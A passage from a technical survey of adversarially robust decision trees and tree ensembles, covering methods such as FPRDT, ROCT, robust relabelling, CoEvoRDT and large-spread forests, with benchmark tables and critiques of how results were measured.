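The forests' deep trees slow down predictions and exact robustness checks, which offsets some of the time saved in training. Users may not need a forest. On the 13 tabular datasets, the best single trees and the best ensembles had similar adversarial accuracy, although forests were about five points more accurate on unaltered inputs. A tree of depth 4 is also readable, and its robustness is trivial to check.

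### Counting errors instead of impurity

GROOT puts each movable point in one child and trains the other child without it. A later split in the other child can create a leaf that misclassifies the point, and GROOT does not count this error even though an attacker could send the point there. *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (Guo, Teng and colleagues, 2022) proves that reducing the worst-case Gini impurity therefore minimises only a lower bound on the tree's robust squared loss. A tree with a low training score may still have a high loss under attack.

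In the Fast Provably Robust Decision Tree (FPRDT), Guo and colleagues minimise the adversarial 0-1 loss, which is the number of training points for which the attacker can reach a leaf that predicts the wrong class. They give two reasons for choosing this loss. Once an attacker is involved, minimising a smooth substitute such as the squared loss is no longer guaranteed to give the fewest errors. Smooth losses also require an iterative solver for every candidate split, while the 0-1 loss needs only counts.

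For each training point, FPRDT records how many of the leaves within reach misclassify it. To split a leaf, it proceeds as follows:

1. *Set aside the lost points.* If a different leaf within reach already misclassifies a point, no split here can save it.
2. *Count the others.* For each class, count the points that can reach only the left child, only the right child, or both.
3. *Try the labels.* Two children with two possible labels each give four combinations, and the six counts are enough to work out the errors for each.
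4. *Move to the next threshold.* The candidates are the same 3n sorted values as in GROOT. At x − ε, a point with value x goes from "only right" to "both", and at x + ε it goes from "both" to "only left". Updating the counts takes constant time.
5. *Split only if the total number of errors falls.*

In Split 1, the best labels are spam on the left and ordinary on the right. These labels misclassify one ordinary message fixed on the left and one spam message fixed on the right. Each of the six movable messages can also reach a wrong leaf, which brings the total to eight errors. Split 2 has six errors, so FPRDT picks it.

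The running time is again n log n per feature. Because of step 5, the number of training errors under attack can never rise as the tree grows. Guo and colleagues found that this number sometimes rose with GROOT and with the robust information gain of Chen and colleagues. "Provably robust" in the method's name refers to this exact count on the training data, not to a certificate for new inputs.

Counting errors can cause a useful split to be rejected, which is the usual reason for growing trees with impurity scores instead. Suppose a node holds 14 spam and 6 ordinary messages, none of them movable, and a split separates 8 of the spam messages from the rest. The Gini impurity falls from 0.42 to 0.30, and a later split might separate the remaining 6 spam and 6 ordinary messages. But the first split leaves the number of errors at six, so FPRDT rejects it. This may be one reason why FPRDT's trees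 were shallow. GROOT's were about 1.8 times as deep on average. Guo and colleagues see the shallowness as protection against overfitting.

### Boosting with a convergence guarantee

Provably Robust AdaBoost (PRAdaBoost) combines these trees. Every training point starts with the same weight, and each round has three steps:

1. Train an FPRDT on the weighted points. Let e be the weighted share of points that an attacker can make this tree misclassify. Stop if e exceeds ½.
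2. Give the tree the voting weight α = ½·ln((1 − e)/e).
3. Multiply the weight of each misclassifiable point by exp(α) and the weight of every other point by exp(−α), so that the next tree concentrates on the vulnerable ones.

Like Andriushchenko and Hein, Guo and colleagues let the attacker choose the worst input for each tree separately, which can only overstate the damage. They prove that after T rounds, the share of training points an attacker can get misclassified is at most

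exp(−2·Σₜ (½ − eₜ)²)

With 100 trees, the bound is 13.5% if each tree has an error of 0.4, and 0.03% if each has an error of 0.3. The bound shrinks exponentially as long as every tree stays clearly better than chance under attack, but this isn't always possible. If two points of different classes are within 2ε of each other on every feature, the attacker can turn both into the same input, and no model can classify both correctly. The training error then can't reach zero, and the trees' weighted errors must drift towards ½.

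### Measured gains

Guo and colleagues compared the methods on nine tabular datasets and nine pairs of image classes. The table shows average adversarial accuracy.

| Training method | Single tree | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.2% | 25.1% (forest) |
| Robust information gain | 65.3% | 67.0% (forest) |
| GROOT | 72.3% | 74.9% (forest) |
| Loss bound | 75.0% | unfinished on three datasets |
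| FPRDT / PRAdaBoost | 78.0% | 79.2% (boosting) |

About half of FPRDT's lead over GROOT comes from three pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, where FPRDT is 13 to 20 points ahead. On the tabular datasets, its lead averages about three points, mostly because of banknotes and Japanese vowels. On the other seven tabular datasets, the lead averages less than one point.

The paper's tally of 16 wins, one tie and one loss against TREANT is also weaker evidence than it looks, because TREANT finished within 12 hours on only five datasets. On the 15 datasets where the loss-bound ensembles finished, PRAdaBoost averages 81.3% adversarial accuracy, compared with their 80.3%. Its main advantage over them is that it trained about ten times faster. Guo and colleagues report only adversarial accuracy, so it is unknown how much clean accuracy the method loses.

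Żychowski, Perrault and Mańdziuk (2024), in *Cultivating Archipelago of Forests*, report a similar ranking on 20 datasets, with adversarial accuracy of 71.8% for GROOT trees, 76.5% for FPRDT and 77.5% for PRAdaBoost. This is weak confirmation, because the paper probably reused many of the earlier paper's results. The two papers share 15 datasets with the same ε, and their scores for GROOT forests agree to three decimals on 14 of them. Summed over all the datasets, training took 6,972 seconds for PRAdaBoost and 246 seconds for single FPRDT trees, so boosting took 28 times as long for one more point of adversarial accuracy.

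### When no first split looks useful

All these methods choose one split at a time and never revise it, so they can fail when a split is useful only in combination with a later one. The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or") data. Suppose five spam messages lie in the bottom-left corner of a plane and five in the top-right, with five ordinary messages in each of the other two corners. A tree that splits the plane vertically down the middle and then splits each half horizontally across the middle classifies all 20 correctly. If every message is more than ε from both lines, no attack within the budget can change these classifications.

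But the first of those splits leaves five spam and five ordinary messages on each side, so the impurity stays at 0.5 and the split appears worthless. If the points are scattered a little within their corners, a threshold near the edge that cuts off two or three messages of one class scores better, so greedy training picks it. Vos and Verwer show both GROOT and TREANT failing on such data, and note that greedy methods can end up no better than random guessing. FPRDT has the same problem, because the middle split leaves the number of errors at ten and step 5 rejects it.

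Greedy training rarely does this badly on real datasets. On datasets where Vos and Verwer could compute the best possible tree, GROOT and TREANT often reached at least 95% of its score. But greedy training alone can't show whether it has missed a much better tree.

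## Optimal trees, relabelling and evolutionary search, from 2021

To measure what greedy training misses, researchers need to compare its trees with the best possible ones. Vos and Verwer made this comparison possible with ROCT (Robust Optimal Classification Trees), first circulated in 2021 and published in June 2022. ROCT chooses all of a tree's splits and leaf labels together, up to a fixed depth. Given enough time, it finds a tree with the fewest possible training errors under attack, even on the XOR data where GROOT and TREANT fail.

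### From two problems to one

Robust training normally contains one problem inside another, since the loss to be minimised is itself a maximum over the attacker's changes. Vos and Verwer prove that the inner problem disappears for a two-class tree under the 0-1 loss, the error count that FPRDT also uses. The attacker can choose among infinitely many altered inputs, but a tree treats all inputs in the same leaf alike, so only the choice of leaf matters. A point is lost exactly when at least one leaf within its reach has the wrong label. Training therefore becomes a single minimisation:

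min Σᵢ [xᵢ can reach a leaf whose label is not yᵢ]

The bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. ROCT writes this as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). For each node m, the variables aⱼₘ show which feature j it tests, and bₘ is its threshold. Each leaf t has a label cₜ. For each training point i, lᵢₘ and rᵢₘ show whether the attacker can send the point left or right at node m, and eᵢ shows whether the point counts as an error. The program minimises Σ eᵢ under four kinds of constraint:

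1. *Each node tests one feature.* The variables aⱼₘ of a node sum to 1.
2. *A point that can go left is marked.* If its value on the chosen feature, minus ε, is at most bₘ, then lᵢₘ = 1.
3. *A point that can go right is marked.* If its value plus ε is above bₘ, then rᵢₘ = 1.
4. *A reachable wrong leaf is an error.* If the marks are 1 all the way down to leaf t and cₜ differs from yᵢ, then eᵢ = 1.

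The constraints never force a variable to be 0, since the solver minimises errors and extra marks could only add them. Users can also replace ε with separate limits for each feature and direction.

In an example with ε = 0.2, an ordinary message A lies at (0.2, 0.2) and two spam messages, B and C, lie at (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3). A split on the first feature at 0.5 keeps A on the left and C on the right, but an attacker can move B to either side. With the left leaf labelled ordinary and the right leaf labelled spam, B counts as an error, and no other single split does better. A tree of depth 2 can protect all three points. It first separates B by testing the second feature at 0.55, then separates A from C by testing the first feature at 0.5.

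Vos and Verwer also express the problem as maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), in which every variable is true or false. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy all the "hard" clauses and as many "soft" ones as it can. The hard clauses encode the rules of the tree, and each point i has a soft clause, "point i is not an error". Since MaxSAT has no numerical variables, each node gets a true-or-false variable for every candidate threshold, in a fixed order. This makes the problem larger, growing with 2ᵈ·n·p for depth d, n points and p features, compared with 2ᵈ·n for the MILP with numerical thresholds.

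### How close greedy trees come

Vos and Verwer tested ROCT on eight datasets of 277 to 6,497 points, with three budgets for each. Every method had 30 minutes per tree, and cross-validation picked the depth. The best version, a MILP solver that started from GROOT's tree, averaged 73.5% adversarial accuracy on test data. The MaxSAT version averaged 72.9%, GROOT 72.6% and ordinary trees 38.8%. TREANT averaged 69.2%, but they substituted a constant prediction whenever it ran out of time, so its average is a poor measure of the quality of its trees.

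The best version of ROCT scored the same as GROOT in 15 of the 24 cases. On the diabetes data, both scored 64.9% at all three budgets, which is what a model gets by always predicting the larger class. ROCT did better on banknotes at ε = 0.07, scoring 82.2% against GROOT's 77.5%.

With two hours per tree, the MaxSAT solver proved its depth-2 trees optimal on six datasets, but did the same for depths up to 4 on only some of them. GROOT's trees were usually within 5% of the optimum and about 13% below it in the worst case.

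A solver can also be useful before it proves that its tree is optimal. At depth 3, MaxSAT found good trees fastest. The MILP took about 10 seconds to match them when it started from GROOT's tree and about 1,000 seconds without a starting tree. After 30 minutes, the versions that can be stopped early had nearly the same training error. Vos and Verwer recommend ROCT for datasets with up to a few thousand points and tens of features.

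### Errors that no model can avoid

Even the best tree may score badly because the attacker is too strong for any model. Under L∞, no model can protect both of two points from opposite classes that differ by at most 2ε on every feature. PRAdaBoost is subject to the same limit.

Counting every such pair would overstate the number of unavoidable errors. If one spam message conflicts with five ordinary ones, a model can resolve all five conflicts by misclassifying the spam message. Vos and Verwer therefore look for the largest matching, the largest set of conflicting pairs in which no point appears twice. Every model makes at least one error on each pair, and no two pairs share a point, so the number of pairs is a lower bound on the number of errors. With 10 points and a matching of size 3, every model makes at least three errors, so none can exceed 70% adversarial accuracy.

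A sufficiently flexible model can reach the bound. Conflicts join points of opposite classes, so by Kőnig's theorem the largest matching is the same size as the smallest set of points that touches every conflict. Setting those points aside removes every conflict, so a model can protect all the others by correctly labelling everything within their reach. The three-point example has no conflicts, so the bound is 100%, although a tree with one split reaches only 67%.

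The bound is fast to compute and needs no trained model, which makes it useful for choosing ε. As ε grows, the bound falls from 100% to the share of the larger class, at which point no model can do better than always predicting that class. Vos and Verwer pick the three values of ε at which the bound has fallen by 25%, 50% and 75% of that range. If 60% of the points belong to the larger class, the bounds at these values are 90%, 80% and 70%.

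The resulting budgets range from 0.01 to 0.03 on the blood-transfusion data and from 0.23 to 0.45 on cylinder-bands, a dataset about printing faults. The first GROOT experiments used a single budget of 0.1, which is too large for the blood-transfusion data but has no effect on the bound for cylinder-bands. Vos acknowledges that the large budgets in the original GROOT paper left models little room to beat a constant prediction.

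This procedure rules out impossible tasks but can still leave uninformative ones. On the diabetes data, the bounds at the three budgets should be about 91%, 83% and 74%. Later work found that the best depth-2 trees reach only 68.6%, 66.8% and 66.1% in training, barely above the 65.1% achieved by always predicting the larger class. Comparing small trees at these budgets can therefore hardly show any difference between methods.

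### New labels for existing trees

The matching idea also improves trees that are already trained. In *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling* (2022), reprinted in Vos's dissertation, Vos and Verwer keep a tree's splits and change only its leaf labels.

Suppose a narrow leaf labelled "spam" holds two spam messages, and an attacker can push ten nearby ordinary messages into it. All ten are errors under attack. Changing the label to "ordinary" misclassifies the two spam messages but removes the ten errors, as long as the attacker can't push those ten messages into another spam leaf.

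With many leaves, the choices interact, because one point can often reach several of them. Trying every labelling of a tree with 32 leaves would mean checking more than four billion. Robust relabelling finds the best one directly:

1. Find all the leaves that each training point can reach.
2. Connect every two points of opposite classes that can reach a common leaf. No labelling of this tree can protect both.
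3. Use the largest matching to find the smallest set of points that touches every connection, and set those points aside.
4. Give each leaf the label of the remaining points that can reach it. They all agree, since no connections are left.

The result is optimal for the given splits and the training data, and the running time is polynomial in the number of points and leaves. The method works for any threat model, because it requires only a list of the leaves each point can reach. Vos and Verwer tested it only under L∞.

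The table shows their results, averaged over ten small datasets. Single trees had a maximum depth of 5, and ensembles had 100 trees. Each arrow points from the result before relabelling to the result after it.

| Model | Adversarial accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 62.8% → 74.8% | 84.5% → 81.7% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 55.7% → 75.0% | 86.3% → 80.5% |
| Ordinary forest | 61.2% → 76.0% | 88.8% → 81.4% |
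| GROOT tree | 76.1% → 77.8% | – |
| GROOT forest | 73.7% → 79.9% | – |

Some of the largest gains came from forests that were no more accurate than a constant prediction. On a dataset about biodegradable chemicals, relabelling raised the ordinary forest's adversarial accuracy from 17.3% to 66.3%. But its clean accuracy fell from 86.8% to 66.3%, which is the share of the larger class, so the relabelled forest seems to predict that class for nearly everything. On the wine data, the relabelled forest scored 49.8% without an attack and 48.2% with one, while a constant prediction would get 63%.

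Relabelling cannot make a tree robust if all its thresholds lie too close to the data. It works better when the splits were already chosen with the attacker in mind. On the chemicals data, relabelling raised the GROOT forest from 64.8% to 78.1%, well above a constant prediction.

Vos and Verwer also compared relabelling with adversarial pruning, which removes conflicting points from the data before ordinary training. Single trees trained on the pruned data averaged 62.6% adversarial accuracy, no better than without pruning. Ordinary training still places thresholds close to the remaining points.

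The size of the matching can also be used as a score for choosing splits during training. Trees grown this way were about as robust as relabelled GROOT trees, but training one on 2,000 points took more than an hour, while relabelling a finished tree took seconds.

### The search for deeper optimal trees

Optimal trees are hard to find even without an attacker. According to *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025), most leading methods do not get past depth three. The fastest ones use dynamic programming, which solves each subtree separately, stores the result and adds up the subtrees' errors.

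With an attacker, the two subtrees can no longer be optimized separately, because the best right subtree depends on the left one. Suppose the attacker can alter a spam message so that it goes to either side of the root. If the left subtree misclassifies the message, the attacker can already evade the tree, so misclassifying it on the right as well adds no further error. But if the left subtree classifies it correctly, a mistake on the right would add an error.

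Two bachelor's theses at TU Delft, where ROCT was also developed, deal with this in different ways. Bien (2023), in *Optimal Robust Decision Trees*, keeps a set of candidates for each subtree instead of only the best one. Each candidate has a lower and an upper bound on its errors. The lower bound assumes that points shared with other subtrees stay inside this one, and the upper bound assumes they are all lost. The algorithm discards a candidate only if its lower bound is at least as high as another candidate's upper bound.

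Bien also does not fix the leaf labels during the search. He calculates the errors under the best labels as a maximum flow through a network, in which each unit of flow runs from a point of one class, through a leaf both points can reach, to a point of the other class. This is equivalent to the matching in robust relabelling. A depth-2 tree has 16 possible labellings, and not having to try each one made an exhaustive search about 16 times faster.

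Bien ran the method on many variations of 18 datasets, with up to 1,000 points and 100 features. It solved every depth-2 problem and most depth-3 problems within five minutes, while exhaustive search solved none at depth 3. Most runs at depths 4 and 5 timed out. The method handles only yes-or-no features, so Bien could not compare it directly with ROCT.

Demirören (2025), in *The Search for Optimal Robust Classification Trees*, works with continuous features but only at depth 2. His algorithm, RobTree, uses branch and bound, which skips whole groups of trees once it can prove that none of them beats the best tree so far. Three results make this possible:

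- *Half the thresholds are enough.* ROCT considers both ends of each point's range, x − ε and x + ε. Demirören proves that x + ε alone suffices. Any other threshold can slide left until it meets the range of a point that always goes left, and no additional point becomes able to cross it.
- *Neighbouring thresholds have similar errors.* Moving the threshold up past one more point can save at most that point. If a split leads to 50 errors and the best tree so far has 40, the search can skip the next ten thresholds.
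- *Leaving out points gives a lower bound.* If the root's threshold lies somewhere between two values, the search temporarily ignores the points between them. The two sides then share no points, and it can solve each one separately.

Demirören used the same datasets and budgets as Vos and Verwer, with a 30-minute time limit. The table shows how long each method took to find a depth-2 tree and prove it optimal.

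| Dataset | ε | ROCT, MILP | ROCT, MaxSAT | RobTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.39 | 376 s | 4 s | under 1 s |
| Blood transfusion | 0.02 | timeout | 46 s | under 1 s |
| Ionosphere | 0.20 | timeout | 424 s | 41 s |
| Banknotes | 0.09 | timeout | 1,354 s | 6 s |
| Wine | 0.03 | timeout | timeout | 682 s |

RobTree finished all 24 cases, while the MILP timed out on 21 and MaxSAT on six. A simpler version, which searches exhaustively and uses only the first two results, was about as fast, and was faster than RobTree on the datasets with more than 30 features.

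The optimal trees averaged 73.3% adversarial accuracy on the training data, compared with 70.9% for GROOT, which found an optimal tree in only two of the 24 cases. On the wine data at ε = 0.03, the optimal tree reached 65.8% and GROOT 58.6%, which was worse than a constant prediction. On test data, RobTree averaged 73.0% and GROOT 71.5%. MaxSAT averaged 73.4% without proving all its trees optimal, so proving optimality on the training data brought no further benefit on new data.

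All these methods train classifiers. In another Delft thesis, Vleeschdraager (2025) studies optimal robust regression trees, which are harder to find because a leaf can predict any number instead of one of two labels.

### Regret as a measure of robustness

If a large budget makes every model fail, adversarial accuracy can no longer separate good models from bad ones. Choosing ε with the matching bound is one solution. Żychowski, Perrault and Mańdziuk (2023), in *Coevolutionary Algorithm for Building Robust Decision Trees under Minimax Regret*, change the measure instead. For a version Z of the whole dataset, altered within the budget, the regret of a model h is

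regret(h, Z) = (best accuracy of any model on Z) − (accuracy of h on Z)

The maximum regret is the largest regret over all allowed versions Z, and the goal of minimax regret training is to find the model that minimizes it.

The paper's example has three loan applicants, two of whom should be accepted. A small change to the data leaves them distinguishable, but a large one makes all three identical, so no model can get more than two right. A tree that accepts everyone always gets two right. A more sensible tree gets all three right on the original data and after the small change, and two after the large change. Both trees have an adversarial accuracy of 2/3, but the maximum regret is 0 for the sensible tree and 1/3 for the tree that accepts everyone.

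A model with low regret can still let most attacks through, as long as no other model would do much better on the same altered data. A spam filter's operator will usually care more about how much spam gets through than about regret.

### Trees and attacks that evolve together

Split scores cannot minimise regret directly, because regret depends on how well other models do on the altered data. Żychowski and colleagues therefore use an evolutionary algorithm, CoEvoRDT, which can optimise any measure it can calculate. It keeps a population of trees and a population of attacks, where each attack is a complete altered copy of the training set.

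1. *Start at random*, with random trees and random changes within the budget.
2. *Evolve the trees* for several generations. The algorithm swaps subtrees between pairs of trees, and replaces, prunes or alters parts of others. It scores every tree against all the attacks and favours the best ones for the next generation.
3. *Evolve the attacks* in the same way, by mixing altered points from two copies and drawing new changes. It scores each attack against the 20 best trees. Using only the single best tree would make all the attacks specialise in it, while an average over all trees could discard an attack that works very well against a few important ones.
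4. *Remember strong opponents.* After each generation, the algorithm treats trees and attacks as strategies in a game and computes a mixed Nash equilibrium. This is a set of probabilities for each side such that neither side could do better by changing its own. It stores these mixtures and uses them in later scoring.
5. *Stop* when the best tree no longer improves, after one more search for attacks aimed specifically at it.

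The researchers prove that the best tree is optimal if, when the search ends, each population contains the best possible response to the other, but evolution does not guarantee that this condition is met.

On 20 datasets, CoEvoRDT had lower maximum regret than all four robust methods it was compared with, averaging 0.131 against 0.155 for FPRDT, the closest competitor. It was the only method trained to minimise regret. When trained for adversarial accuracy, it came first on 13 of the 20 datasets, but its lead was statistically significant on only five of them. FPRDT came first on the other seven, with a significant lead on three. Average adversarial accuracy was 76.7% for CoEvoRDT and 76.5% for FPRDT.

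CoEvoRDT took two to eight times as long as FPRDT. On Fashion-MNIST, one run of CoEvoRDT took 79 seconds and reached 54.4% adversarial accuracy, while four runs of FPRDT took 80 seconds and the best reached 54.5%. But even the best of 100 FPRDT trees had a maximum regret of 0.282, compared with 0.238 for a single run of CoEvoRDT. Adding FPRDT's tree to CoEvoRDT's starting population gave the best or joint best adversarial accuracy on all 20 datasets.

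The measurements are weaker than the comparison suggests. Żychowski and colleagues estimated adversarial accuracy and regret from 100,000 random perturbations, because they saw no straightforward way to compute exact values. But a single tree's adversarial accuracy can be computed exactly by checking its leaves one by one. Random perturbations easily miss the worst case. In this test, an ordinary tree scored 86.2% on the digits 2 and 6 at ε = 0.3, although exact attacks at the same budget reduce an ordinary forest to 0%. The regret figures are probably too low, because they rely on the same random perturbations and compare each model with a greedy CART tree instead of the best possible model.

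### Islands of trees

In December 2024, Żychowski and colleagues extended the method to forests. Their algorithm, ICoEvoRDF, runs ten populations of trees and attacks, called islands, each trained on its own bootstrap sample. The islands form a ring, and every 40 generations each one copies its best trees and attacks to its two neighbours. This spreads good solutions while keeping the islands different.

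The final forest has only ten trees, the best from each island. Each tree's vote is weighted by its probability in a mixed Nash equilibrium between these trees and the attacks from all the islands. A tree that helps against attacks the others cannot handle can therefore get more weight than one that merely does well on average.

| Ensemble | Adversarial accuracy | Maximum regret | Total training time |
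|---|---|---|---|
| PRAdaBoost | 77.5% | 0.146 | 6,972 s |
| Boosted CoEvoRDT trees | 78.2% | 0.086 | 7,606 s |
| ICoEvoRDF, equal votes | 77.9% | 0.098 | – |
| ICoEvoRDF | 78.4% | 0.082 | 6,845 s |

The accuracies and regrets are averages over the same 20 datasets. ICoEvoRDF had the best adversarial accuracy on 17 of them, with statistical significance on nine, and the lowest regret on all 20. Its average lead over PRAdaBoost in adversarial accuracy is less than one point. The islands can run in parallel, which cuts the training time by a factor of eight to ten, whereas boosting must train its trees in sequence.

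The researchers report computing adversarial accuracy with the exact program of Kantchelian and colleagues, which makes these forest results more reliable than the sampled ones from 2023. The single-tree results may be less reliable, because the average scores for GROOT, FPRDT and CoEvoRDT match the 2023 averages to three decimals and so are probably the old estimates. The researchers still estimate regret from random perturbations, and they do not report clean accuracy in the main comparisons.

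## Ensembles built so that robustness can be checked, from 2020

Robust training does not by itself make an ensemble easy to check. Gerlach and colleagues found that both ordinary and robust forests take about ten times as long to check as boosted trees. In 2020, the Venice group behind TREANT began working on training methods to keep this time low, although Gerlach and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had designed one. The Venice group's ensembles follow structural rules that limit how many trees an attacker can affect by changing one feature.

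### One group of features for each tree

If an attacker can set b features to any value, no margin around a threshold is wide enough to stop the attack. In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) therefore divide the features at random into 2b + 1 groups of roughly equal size and train one tree on each group. Only one tree can use each feature, so changing b features can change at most b votes.

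With b = 1 there are three trees. If all three classify a spam message correctly, the spammer can flip only one vote, and the forest still flags the message by two votes to one. If only two classify it correctly, flipping one of their votes lets the message through. The design ensures that an attack leaves most votes unchanged, but some of those votes may already be wrong. With a single set of 2b + 1 trees, the guarantee therefore holds only if all of them classify the unaltered input correctly.

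Such a small forest would rarely be accurate enough. The algorithm therefore repeats the procedure r times with new random groups and keeps a set of trees only if the set beats a constant prediction on the training data. An attacker can now affect at most rb of the r(2b + 1) trees, and a prediction is safe if fewer than r/2 trees get the unaltered input wrong. For b = 1 and r = 33, the forest has 99 trees. If 16 are wrong, 83 are right, and flipping 33 of those leaves a majority of 50. If 17 are wrong, the attack may leave only 49 correct trees, which is not a majority.

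A larger b makes this condition harder to meet. The share of wrong trees must stay below one in six for b = 1 and below one in 22 for b = 5, even though each tree has fewer features to work with when b is larger.

A more detailed check of a particular input can often prove more. For each feature, the check counts the trees that classify the input correctly and test that feature on the input's path. It counts the trees that an increase in the feature could affect separately from those that a decrease could affect, and keeps the larger count. If the b largest counts add up to fewer votes than the attacker needs, no attack exists. On breast-cancer data, with a forest trained for b = 3, this check certified 87.6% of inputs against two altered features, while an exhaustive search found that 90.0% were robust. For a forest trained for b = 1, it certified none, although 67.0% were robust, because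 two features can affect two of every three trees.

The table shows the accuracy of forests of about 100 trees on a spam email dataset with 57 features. The second row gives results for an older method that gives each tree a random 20% of the features.

| Forest | No attack | One feature altered | Two features altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| Random subsets | 90% | 82% | 70% |
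| Partitioned, b = 1 | 93% | 81% | 34% |
| Partitioned, b = 3 | 90% | 83% | 75% |
| Partitioned, b = 5 | 86% | 83% | 77% |

Partitioning the features among the trees makes the forest far more robust than an ordinary one, but most of the gain comes from giving each tree fewer features, which random subsets also do. Partitioning adds one point over random subsets when the attacker alters one feature, and up to seven when the attacker alters two. Training for a larger b than the attacker's real budget helps, but clean accuracy falls further as b grows.

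The method also needs enough informative features to share among the trees. In the journal version of the same paper, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2021) tested attacks on three of the wine data's 13 features. Their best partitioned forest used b = 5, so each tree had only one or two features. It scored 61.1% under attack, less than the roughly 73% from always predicting the larger class.

### Features that work together

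Partitioning loses any information that lies in a combination of features. On the XOR data on which greedy training failed, a tree that uses only one coordinate can do no better than guessing, however well it is trained.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, discuss this loss and use a similar design. They divide the features into T groups and train one model on each, without repeating the procedure. An altered feature can then change at most one vote, which narrows the gap between the two leading classes by at most two. The prediction is therefore certified against changes to as many features as half the gap, rounded down. If 21 models vote 15 to 6, the gap is 9 and the prediction withstands changes to any four features. Four flipped votes would leave the count at 11 to 10, and a fifth would change the prediction.

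This certificate needs only one prediction from each model. If the groups overlap, as they do across the repeated rounds of a partitioned forest, finding the largest number of features that can be certified is NP-hard in general, so the Venice group had to rely on bounds or exhaustive search.

Hammoudeh and Lowd trained LightGBM models on two tabular datasets, one for predicting temperatures and one for house prices. The ensemble predicts the median of its models' outputs. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 3 °C of the true temperature or 15% of the true price.

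| Dataset | Features | Altered features withstood by at least half the predictions | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 128 | 1 | 85.3% |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 76.1% |
| House prices | 352 | 1 | 84.6% |
| House prices | 352 | 3 | 65.5% |

Withstanding changes to three more features lowers accuracy by nine points on the weather data, and withstanding changes to two more lowers it by 19 points on the housing data. The best earlier certified method hides random features and takes a vote over many such versions of the input. It guaranteed robustness to a change in one feature on each dataset, with accuracies of 75.2% and 67.2%. It used linear models because it does not work with trees, but partitioning also did better when Hammoudeh and Lowd restricted it to linear models.

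### Thresholds kept far apart

Giving each feature to a single tree is stricter than necessary if the attacker can move features only a short way. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, let trees share a feature as long as their thresholds on it are far enough apart. An ensemble is large-spread for a budget ε if, whenever two different trees test the same feature at thresholds v and v′,

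|v − v′| > 2ε

A feature's value can then be within ε of thresholds in at most one tree, so changing that feature by up to ε can affect only that tree. Thresholds within the same tree can be arbitrarily close together.

Suppose three trees each test feature 1, at thresholds of 10, 12 and 17, and an attacker can change its value by up to 2. If an input's value is 11, the attacker can move it anywhere from 9 to 13. Lowering it to 10 makes the first tree misclassify the input, and raising it above 12 makes the second tree do so. No single value does both, so the forest still classifies the input correctly by two votes to one, even though two of its trees are vulnerable when checked separately. Ordinary ensembles are hard to check because the changes that make different trees err can conflict in this way.

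The thresholds 12 and 17 cannot conflict in this way, because they are 5 apart and 2ε is 4. If the first threshold were 7 instead of 10, the whole ensemble would be large-spread.

An L0 attacker can move a feature any distance, so no gap is wide enough. The trees therefore cannot share any features, and the condition amounts to feature partitioning.

### Checking a vote

In a large-spread ensemble, attacks on different trees change different features, so an attacker can combine them freely. The check takes three steps:

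1. For each tree, find the smallest change that leads to a wrong vote. A tree that is already wrong needs no change.
2. Sort the trees by the size of this change and take the cheapest ones until they form a majority.
3. Combine their changes and compare the total with ε. The prediction is robust exactly when the total exceeds ε or too few trees can be fooled.

Suppose there are five trees and ε = 1. One tree is already wrong, two become wrong with changes of size 0.5 and 0.9, and no change within the budget makes the other two wrong. Under L∞, the combined change has size 0.9, the larger of the two, so the attack succeeds. The combined size is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 under L1 and √(0.5² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.03 under L2. Both exceed ε, so the prediction is robust under those two norms.

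For m trees with N nodes in total, the check takes O(N + m log m) time because it visits each node once and then sorts the trees. The attacker's best strategy is to target the trees whose votes can be changed with the smallest changes to the input, since every vote counts the same.

### Pruning and shifting

Ordinary forests don't satisfy the condition. Calzavara and colleagues found that any two trees from such a forest already violated it, because important features recur throughout the forest, often with the same thresholds. Even when a suitable subset of a given size might exist, finding it is NP-hard. Their algorithm therefore picks trees greedily and moves thresholds where it has to:

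1. Train an ordinary random forest several times larger than needed, and start the new ensemble with one random tree.
2. Find the tree with the fewest features that conflict with the ensemble, and add it.
3. For each pair of thresholds that are too close, lower the smaller one and raise the larger one by a random amount. Repeat until no conflicts remain, or discard the tree after a set number of passes.
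4. Return to step 2 until the ensemble has enough trees or no candidates are left.

With thresholds of 10, 12 and 17 and ε = 2, the algorithm might shift the first two by 2.5 each, to 7.5 and 14.5. They no longer conflict, but 14.5 is now too close to 17, so another pass must separate them. These shifts ignore the training data, so they can reduce accuracy. To make large ensembles feasible, the researchers also divide the features into a few groups, build a smaller large-spread ensemble on each group and merge the results.

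Training 75 trees took at most a few minutes. Training 101 trees of depth 6 on web spam took half an hour at the largest budget, because many thresholds for that dataset lie close together.

The table compares ensembles of that size with ordinary forests under L∞, at the largest budget tested on each dataset. Each arrow goes from the ordinary forest's result to the large-spread forest's. A range means the verifier ran out of time on some inputs.

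| Dataset | ε | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 vs. 6 | 0.015 | 99% → 99% | 62–72% → 94% |
| T-shirts vs. dresses | 0.015 | 96% → 92% | 50–52% → 89% |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98% → 88% | 78% → 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% → 85% | 81% → 82% |

On images, the large-spread ensembles are much more robust and lose little or no clean accuracy. Results are worse on the two security datasets. The malware detector makes six times as many errors without an attack, and the web-spam filter loses nine points of clean accuracy while gaining only one point under attack. On web spam, the ordinary forest relied partly on features that are nearly always zero, whose useful thresholds are hard to spread out.

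Calzavara and colleagues ran SILVA, an existing verifier that is exact under L∞, on the ordinary digit forest, and their own checker on the large-spread one. With a limit of one minute per image, SILVA took 14,448 seconds for about 4,200 images and left 190 undecided. Raising the limit to ten minutes still left 166 undecided. The new checker decided every image in 129 seconds. The two programs checked different models, so the comparison doesn't show how SILVA would perform on the large-spread forest.

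### Boosted trees and the knapsack problem

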